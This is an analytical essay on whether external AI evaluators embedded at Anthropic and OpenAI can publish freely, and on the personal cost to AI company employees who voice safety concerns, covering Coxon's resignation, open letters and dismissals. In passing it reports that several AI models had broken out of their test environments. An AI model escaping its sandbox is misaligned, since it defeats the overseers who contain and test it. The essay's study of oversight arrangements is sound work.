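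A company can also cut off a researcher's access. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on its platform. Facebook said the researchers' browser tool broke its terms by collecting data, while the researchers said the company was silencing them. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) argued that AI companies' terms of service have a chilling effect. Some researchers feared that testing a model for dangerous behavior, or publishing what they found, would get their account suspended or lead to legal action.

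Still, professors criticize AI companies constantly, and often by name. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, kept her name on the 2021 paper about language models, though some of her coauthors had to remove theirs. A tenured professor with public funding may need nothing from a frontier AI company, particularly if she can do her research on models that anyone can download. But someone who wants to study how the most capable models behave before release needs access from the companies that build them.

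### What evaluators may see and publish

Outside evaluators have good reasons to want close access to AI companies, even though it makes them less independent. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's own monitoring and procedures, which outsiders can't normally inspect.

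In September 2026 both Anthropic and Sam Altman promised evaluators employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started to receive it and that METR would publish its results. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require redactions in predefined categories of sensitive information, but it decides what falls into them.

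OpenAI followed in November, making agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce that let it seek redactions and ask for publication delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's terms, as does the announcement quoted in Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's terms.

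| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training records and staff | A handful of models and selected tests, with OpenAI deciding on requests for more |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require them in set categories | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable | OpenAI can request them for intellectual property and other non-public information |
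| Other limits on publishing | No veto | Restrictions on using what employees say | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |

Transluce acknowledges that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, and OpenAI must approve the staff it sends. Transluce also can't publish results about internal models, a serious restriction because the risks Apollo describes can arise long before a model is released. But the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get Transluce's complete findings, so OpenAI's managers can't withhold them from the people who oversee safety.

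Evaluators gain a lot from being allowed to say that a company removed material from their reports. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, but METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether any finding depended on it. Transluce and Apollo have similar rights at OpenAI. If a company deleted the evidence that its monitoring had missed an attack, the evaluator could still report that the monitoring was weak and that the company had withheld the evidence. Readers couldn't check the conclusion, but they would know what to ask the company about.

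The OpenAI agreements offer much less to an employee who is afraid to speak out. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That employee therefore can't use them as a confidential channel. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

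Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. The rule has a sensible purpose, since an employee may be mistaken or repeating a rumor. Apollo could still use an approved employee's tip to decide where to look.

### Why a critical report might cost future access

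The right to publish protects the current report, but it doesn't oblige the company to invite the evaluator back. Transluce and OpenAI intend to arrange a larger assessment in early 2027, with broader access. They haven't settled the details, so Transluce will probably be negotiating them while it writes its first report.

Suppose an evaluator has a 90% chance of being invited back after each assessment, so it can expect to do nine more. If a harsh passage lowers that chance to 80% just once, the expected number falls to eight. If the evaluator is always harsh and the chance is always 80%, the number falls to four. Someone there who cares only about safety might therefore leave out a minor criticism, because a later assessment could uncover something much worse. She could make that choice sincerely each time and still publish a series of reports that make the company look better than it is.

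METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and none of them had the right to approve it. This was an improvement on earlier arrangements, which required METR to submit some reports for approval. But METR has openly said that it let any company leave the project silently, partly because its work relies on strong relationships with these companies. It also set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies, and in some cases left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment.

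METR mentions these omissions while explaining how its relationships with companies affected its judgment, so it evidently thought the two were connected, even though leaving out a shaky, peripheral claim is good editing. Few organizations admit to such influence, and METR stands by its conclusions.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic announced its terms after the article appeared in September, but they don't remove either problem.

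METR is less exposed to financial pressure. Its page about its work says it has accepted no funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of frontier AI companies. It does use a significant amount of free access to the companies' models. Goodfire's position is more awkward. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. He also thinks Goodfire's assessment looks a lot like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

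An evaluator's staff may also want to work for the company they assess. Balesni, for example, helped found Apollo Research before joining OpenAI. The protocols OpenAI published in November cover conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, which usually make people wait before moving between an evaluator and the company it evaluated. The wait gives assessors less reason to write a favorable report in the hope of being hired.

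There is some evidence that evaluators don't lose access when they criticize AI companies. In a May 2026 review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the danger of models automating AI research. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR much wider access. In its November review, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

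Anthropic clearly tolerated some disagreement. It may have had little choice, because a company that publicly invites an evaluator in would look bad if it ended the evaluator's access after a critical report. METR's access to a private version of the risk report and extensive internal data probably improved its November criticism. These reviews can't show what METR would have written if it had needed nothing from Anthropic.

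### Job seekers and junior safety researchers

A student who wants to work at a frontier AI company has reason to be careful online. She doesn't know who will interview her, and an old post may be all the interviewer knows about her. If she deletes a draft criticizing Anthropic's safety rules, she gives up a little attention to avoid a risk she can't estimate. She is also more exposed than a senior researcher because she has hardly any record that might outweigh one blunt post.

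AI companies have hired some critics, but most of the known ones had criticized a different company. A student can't tell from Anthropic's hiring of Jan Leike, who had criticized OpenAI, how Anthropic would treat an applicant who had criticized Anthropic. If she hopes to apply to all five frontier companies, the safest course is to criticize none of them, even if each would happily hire a rival's critic.

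There is very little evidence of how often this happens. Nobody seems to have published a survey of whether applicants to frontier AI companies withheld criticism to stay employable. Detailed first-person accounts are also scarce, perhaps because publishing one is as risky as publishing the criticism.

The closest testimony concerns funders rather than AI companies. *Doing EA Better* (2023), an anonymous group's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticized effective altruism, a movement whose donors support much AI safety research. The group wrote that many people probably agreed with them but had kept quiet because speaking publicly could damage their careers and their chances of getting grants. They didn't say how many people had told them this. People who depend on AI companies might have the same fear, because the same people often apply to both nonprofits and companies, but the post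 doesn't show this.

Junior researchers have other reasons to keep quiet. Someone in her first year at a safety nonprofit may be sitting opposite the person whose papers she studied at university, and she may fear looking naive much more than losing a future job at OpenAI. She may also know that she understands the subject less well than that person does. People who apply to a company presumably think better of it than people who don't, so applicants would criticize it less even if they had nothing to fear.

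### Telling dependence from honest agreement

A useful test would change what someone stands to lose without changing what she knows or believes. For example, if 200 qualified academics applied to an AI company for 100 grants of computing credits, the company could choose the winners by lottery, and a researcher could count how many in each group later published criticism of the company. If 30% of the losers and 20% of the winners did, the 10-point gap would be within the margin of error of about 12 points, so several companies would need to pool their results. The winners might also have used the credits to study different questions, so the researcher would have to compare papers on similar topics.

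Early drafts and the recorded reasons for each change would best show whether an evaluator's dependence on a company influenced its findings. They could show whether the evaluator cut a claim because a new test contradicted it, which is honest correction, or because the claim might endanger the next agreement, even though the evidence hadn't changed. An evaluation group could also give the same evidence to a second team with no plans to work with the company and see whether it reached harsher conclusions.

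A law guaranteeing evaluators continued access regardless of what they write would provide another test. If their reports on similar evidence became noticeably harsher after it passed, the earlier ones had probably been too gentle. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

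Testing whether job seekers soften their criticism would be cheaper. A university could compare students' private and named reviews of a real company's safety policy, much as a survey can compare employees' private and named answers. If the named reviews were kinder, and much more so among students who wanted to work for that company, concern about jobs would be a likely reason. If the difference were just as large among students with no interest in the industry, that would suggest ordinary politeness.

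## Whether public and donor support has lowered the cost

In 2024 an employee who criticized a frontier AI company could count on sympathy mainly from people who already worried about AI. By autumn 2026 she might reach millions of readers overnight, hear senators agree with her and find a donor-funded job. More employees were also signing open letters, and apparently more of them gave their names. If this support has made speaking out less risky, it could be because companies are more reluctant to retaliate or because retaliation is easier to live with. The first matters more to an employee who wants to keep her job.

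### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, 27, had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he announced in seven posts on X that he was leaving. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers expressed fears in private that they toned down for the press (quoted in Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026).

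Coxon's first post had 169 million views by 13 September, according to the blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). Jan Leike's post about resigning from OpenAI in 2024 had about 6 million, and Mrinank Sharma's about leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had about 1 million. Views overstate readership, because one person can see a post several times or scroll past it, but Coxon's audience was still far larger than theirs.

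The next critic may not be able to repeat this. Coxon attributed the response to timing, because several AI models had recently broken out of their test environments (Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*). paddo thinks the posts spread because Coxon's former colleagues confirmed them. Someone who gave the same warning without recent incidents like these, or without colleagues to confirm it, might get an audience closer to Sharma's.

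The best-known of those colleagues, Anthropic's alignment science lead Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10% (Stanciuc). Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, wrote in a personal capacity that the company's more senior employees were more worried (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". The company's official statement to CBS was more conventional and praised its safeguards (paddo). Nothing public suggests that Anthropic punished Hubinger or Marks, or took legal action against Coxon.

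Zvi Mowshowitz called these replies a preference cascade, the kind of chain reaction that Kuran described. That may be partly right, but Hubinger wasn't revealing a hidden view, because he had written publicly about catastrophic risks from AI for years.

Anthropic's staff could conclude from his reply that it was safe to call AI dangerous, but they learned much less about whether it was safe to accuse their own managers of recklessness. Coxon had accused both companies of acting irresponsibly, whereas Hubinger agreed about the danger and added that he believed Anthropic was "trying its best". Amodei disagreed with Coxon about the remedy. Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, and Amodei had just published an essay arguing that companies could pace AI development without halting training.

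Coxon also disclosed very little that was secret. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). Anthropic therefore had little reason to accuse him of breaching confidentiality. An engineer who released a confidential document showing that her company had skipped a test could face that accusation even if she had a large audience.

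### What resigning cost him

Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested. He still has shares in OpenAI. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, and giving up the shares probably made people more willing to believe him. Someone who stays at her company, or waits for her shares to vest before speaking, may get less public support.

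Critics mostly attacked Coxon's credentials and motives. They pointed to his short time at Anthropic and his work on pretraining rather than alignment. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) notes that some skeptics see warnings like his as a way to make AI products seem all-powerful. Coxon had anticipated the charge, writing that this was not a marketing stunt. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "doomer posting".

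Others suspected a coordinated campaign. *The Wall Street Journal* had published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his first post, timing that paddo attributes to an ordinary press embargo. The media company Pirate Wires later alleged, citing unnamed sources, that a public relations firm had booked his interviews, although he had denied working with outside organizations. The forum post *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public* (SmokingJoe, 2026) repeated the allegation. If the allegation is true, it casts doubt on Coxon's candor, but it doesn't affect what Hubinger and Marks wrote.

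Coxon doesn't seem to have publicly reported any threats or lawsuits. He said he might next write independent commentary or work for an auditor or a regulator, and Gizmodo wrote that he clearly had more choices than a week earlier. That is probably true of work outside the AI companies. He said he was leaving the industry, so his case can't show whether a frontier AI company would hire him.

### The response from lawmakers

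Lawmakers responded more widely than they had to earlier warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic staff, according to a Reuters report published by BNN Bloomberg, *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026). Dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for urgent action. Their proposals included a compulsory "kill switch" for AI systems, a pause on advanced AI and a new select committee, according to Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026). Republican leaders showed little urgency, and the House was due to sit for only four more days before the November election. One senior Democrat thought Coxon was wrong and that extreme predictions usually damage a person's credibility, but would only say so anonymously.

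None of the proposals Solender lists would protect an employee who speaks out. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would, but it is still in committee. Coxon's message got a great deal of attention, but it didn't make it legally safer for anyone else to speak out.

New York City's council went a little further when its speaker, Julie Menin, invited AI whistleblowers to a hearing on 5 October. Coxon confirmed that he would testify. According to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026), the other expected witnesses included Daniel Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind employee. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta each agreed to send a representative, three of them after Menin's office warned that it could subpoena them.

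All three critics had already left their companies. The current employees on the list were there to represent their employers. A safety researcher still at one of the companies could in principle have asked to testify against her company's policy, but she would have had to sit a few feet from a colleague defending it.

### Awards, legal help and donor-funded jobs

Menin has proposed paying whistleblowers a share of the fines that the city recovers from AI companies they report. The SEC already runs a similar program for violations of securities law. When someone's information leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the SEC pays them 10% to 30% of what it collects. Its largest award, in 2023, was nearly $279 million.

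Awards for reporting an AI safety violation would probably be much smaller. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and whistleblowers have no right to a share of it under the law. If a city or state collected $1 million and paid 20% to the employee who reported the violation, she would get $200,000, or about 5% of the $3.65 million that the imaginary safety researcher stood to lose if her company dismissed her. The money might also take years to arrive. Coxon would have received nothing, because he didn't report a specific violation of law.

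Free legal help is more widely useful, since an employee may need it before she has decided whether to speak. The Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig represented the 2024 right-to-warn group without charge. Psst, a nonprofit that Amber Scorah cofounded, lets technology workers store information securely and helps them find lawyers. Legal help can keep an employee from accidentally breaching a confidentiality agreement and may make a company more careful about how it treats her, but it doesn't replace lost salary.

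Donors also pay for many of the jobs that former insiders take. METR, which has hired several former OpenAI employees, received about $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, which pools money from large donors. The money was for METR's research, and METR presumably hired these people for their skills. A researcher who spoke out but lacked the skills METR needed couldn't expect a job there.

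Even with a job like this, she would usually earn much less. Suppose the same imaginary researcher, who earned $1 million a year, finds nonprofit work at $300,000. Over three years she would lose $2.1 million in pay, plus the $2 million in unvested shares. Donors would need about $41 million to compensate ten people like her in full. They could much more easily afford emergency grants of, say, $100,000, which would help a contractor without savings a lot but make little difference to a senior researcher with savings.

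Nobody seems to have published a total for what donors have given to former AI insiders, or a list of who received it. Some groups are probably much less likely than others to get help:

- People who complained only inside the company, because donors may never hear of them.
- Contractors, salespeople and junior engineers, who rarely have the research record that a safety nonprofit wants.
- People whose employer accuses them of misconduct, at least until someone has examined the accusation.
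- People whose complaint is about discrimination or working conditions, which is outside what most AI safety donors fund.

Public pressure has probably saved some critics more money than donors have given them. *The New York Times* reported in 2024 that Kokotajlo had been prepared to lose OpenAI shares worth about $1.7 million rather than promise not to criticize the company. When OpenAI dropped that requirement under press scrutiny, little-known former employees benefited as well as Kokotajlo.

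### Whether fame replaces lost pay

Some critics have profited from becoming well known. Leopold Aschenbrenner published a widely read series of essays about AI soon after OpenAI dismissed him, and investors then put money into his new firm. But they were backing his forecasts about AI, which could have attracted investors even if he had never complained about OpenAI's security.

Fame does not always protect a critic. Sarah Wynn-Williams's memoir about working at Facebook was a bestseller in 2025, but that September Louise Haigh, a British member of Parliament, said Wynn-Williams was close to bankruptcy because of the damages she faced under her agreement with Meta. Although she had reportedly not had to pay any damages by then, the possibility could easily frighten others who had signed similar terms.

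Coxon's later income isn't public. Fees for articles and talks tend to fall as interest fades, while a frontier researcher's pay might have kept rising for years. Media attention is also limited, so if 20 researchers resigned with the same warning in one month, the last would probably get very few interviews, even though she had given up as much as the first.

### Three open letters

The share of signatories who withhold their names seems to have fallen since 2024:

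| Letter | Signatories when counted | Anonymous share | Request | Position of company leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Right to Warn, June 2024 | 13 | 46% | That AI companies let staff criticize them and warn the public | None signed |
| We Will Not Be Divided, February 2026 | Over 450 | About 50% | That Google and OpenAI refuse certain military uses of their models | OpenAI's chief executive took a similar position |
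| *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), July 2026 | 1,171 | Reportedly about 20% | That the US government support tools for slowing AI development | Many signed |

The 2024 count included former employees, who had less to lose. Two of the eight former employees withheld their names, compared with four of the five people who still worked at a frontier AI company. The organizers of the February letter accepted only current employees, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. Among current employees, the anonymous share therefore fell from 80% to about 50%, and then perhaps to around 20%. This looks like a steeper and steadier decline, but the 80% comes from only five people. If one of them had chosen differently, it would have been 60% or 100%.

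The larger problem is that the three groups took very different risks. The 2024 signatories told their own companies to change how they treated critics. The July 2026 signatories asked the government to act, and their bosses had signed the same statement. Those bosses included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement, which did not call for anyone to slow down immediately, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. An OpenAI researcher who signed was publicly agreeing with her employer. Some people may even have felt pressure to sign, or to show their managers that they had.

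The February letter was an intermediate case, because its signatories made demands of their own companies but Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that he would hold to the same limits on military use. About half of the signatories still withheld their names. Some may have been more worried about the government than about their managers, since the Defense Department was threatening to penalize Anthropic for taking the same position. Foreign staff in particular might not want officials to see their names. The anonymous share therefore reflects any fear a signatory had, whether of managers or of the government, as well as shyness and a dislike of publicity.

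The number of anonymous signatories may not have fallen, since half of 450 is 225 and 20% of 1,171 is about 234. Almost all of the growth between February and July would then have come from people willing to give their names. Hundreds of employees may have become less afraid, or the July letter may have attracted hundreds of people who had never been afraid to sign something their chief executive supported. The two letters also drew on different companies, so many of the anonymous signatories were probably different people.

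Greater fear could even reduce the share of signatories who are anonymous. Organizers have to verify anonymous signatories, so an employee who signs anonymously still has to trust a stranger with her name. Suppose 100 people sign a letter, 50 of them anonymously, and a dismissal then frightens 30 of the anonymous signatories out of signing the next one. If everyone else signs again in the same way, the anonymous share falls from 50% to 29% (20 out of 70).

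The personal comments on the July statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, are slightly better evidence of openness, because signatories wrote them in their own words. Leo Gao of OpenAI described the world as "locked in a deadly race". Christian Ryan of Anthropic introduced himself as a foreign national and supported an American-led effort. But only 76 comments accompanied the 1,171 signatures, and the featured ones mostly criticized competition in general, not a particular company's decisions.

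### The October dismissals

OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni about three weeks after Coxon resigned. All three had publicly supported slowing down or raised safety concerns in September, when sympathy for such views was highest. OpenAI denies that the dismissals were related to their speaking out, and the public evidence doesn't settle the matter. If the researchers are right that they were, widespread public support did not protect even well-known employees with powerful allies. Otherwise, the case is little evidence of how the company treats employees' opinions.

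Support could also make some kinds of speech riskier. An embarrassing detail about a test does a company little harm when few people outside the industry listen to safety researchers, but it could do a lot of harm when members of Congress are calling for new laws and the company is preparing to sell shares to the public. Managers might then become more tolerant of general warnings, which they often make themselves, and much stricter about who discusses particular incidents with outsiders. This would fit both the friendly response to Hubinger and the dismissals at OpenAI, but so would OpenAI's explanation that the three people it dismissed had mishandled sensitive information.

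OpenAI employees had many examples of people who spoke out safely. By early September, more than 1,300 people had signed the July statement (Nolan), and two members of OpenAI's safety staff had posted that AI companies should slow down (paddo, who doesn't name them). These examples should reassure someone who wants to voice a similar opinion, but someone with evidence of a failed test would probably pay more attention to what happened to Korbak.

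### Support for people who stay

Public support helps employees who resign more than those who stay. Those who resign no longer need their manager's approval, and journalists, lawmakers and donors can help them. An employee who stays still needs computing power, good projects and invitations to meetings, which only her employer can provide. Praise from a senator won't get her back onto an internal mailing list, and it might convince her colleagues that they can't trust her with the information shared there.

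Publicity gives a little protection to prominent employees who stay in their jobs. Dismissing Hubinger the week after he agreed with Coxon would have confirmed many people's worst suspicions about Anthropic just before its planned stock offering. Anthropic also had little ground for objecting to what he wrote because, according to a headline in The Straits Times, it has warned investors that AI may pose "existential risks to humanity".

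If support mainly helps employees who leave, it could also change who stays. Coxon urged researchers at AI companies to consider whether to keep their heads down or call for different conditions (Nolan). If the most worried employees respond by resigning, the public will hear more warnings, but the companies will have fewer people who might notice the next problem and object to it.

### A letter or survey that would test the claim

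A future letter would be more informative if signing it carried some risk. It could criticize a specific decision by a named company, such as releasing a model before an evaluator had finished testing it. Only that company's current employees would be invited to sign, and its executives would not have endorsed the letter. The organizers should publish the number of named and anonymous signatures by team and seniority, as well as how many people they invited and how many later withdrew. If a large share of the junior staff signed by name and still had their jobs and projects a year later, that would be good evidence that the cost had fallen.

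The organizers could also test whether support leads more employees to sign by name. They could invite 1,000 employees and tell a randomly chosen half that a fund will pay the legal costs of any signatory whom the company punishes. If 28% of those told about the fund signed by name, compared with 20% of the others, the eight-point gap would exceed the margin of error of about five points. Employees talk to one another, which would probably shrink the gap. The fund would have to be real, and it should cover every signatory, whichever invitation they got.

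As an easier test, the organizers of the July statement could ask signatories who still work for the same company to sign the identical text again. If signatories at OpenAI were much less willing to do so than those at Anthropic, the October dismissals would be one likely reason, though some people might have changed their minds about the policy. The result would still only cover speech that company leaders had approved.

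Support might make punishment less likely, or it might make punishment easier to survive. To separate the two, researchers could ask the same employees every year how likely they think their company would be to dismiss them for a particular disclosure, and how long they would then expect to be out of work. They should ask separately about expressing an opinion and about giving evidence to an outside evaluator. Suppose that over two years the average expected chance of dismissal for giving evidence stays at 10%, while the expected time out of work falls from nine months to three. Employees would then believe that support had made punishment easier to survive but no less likely.
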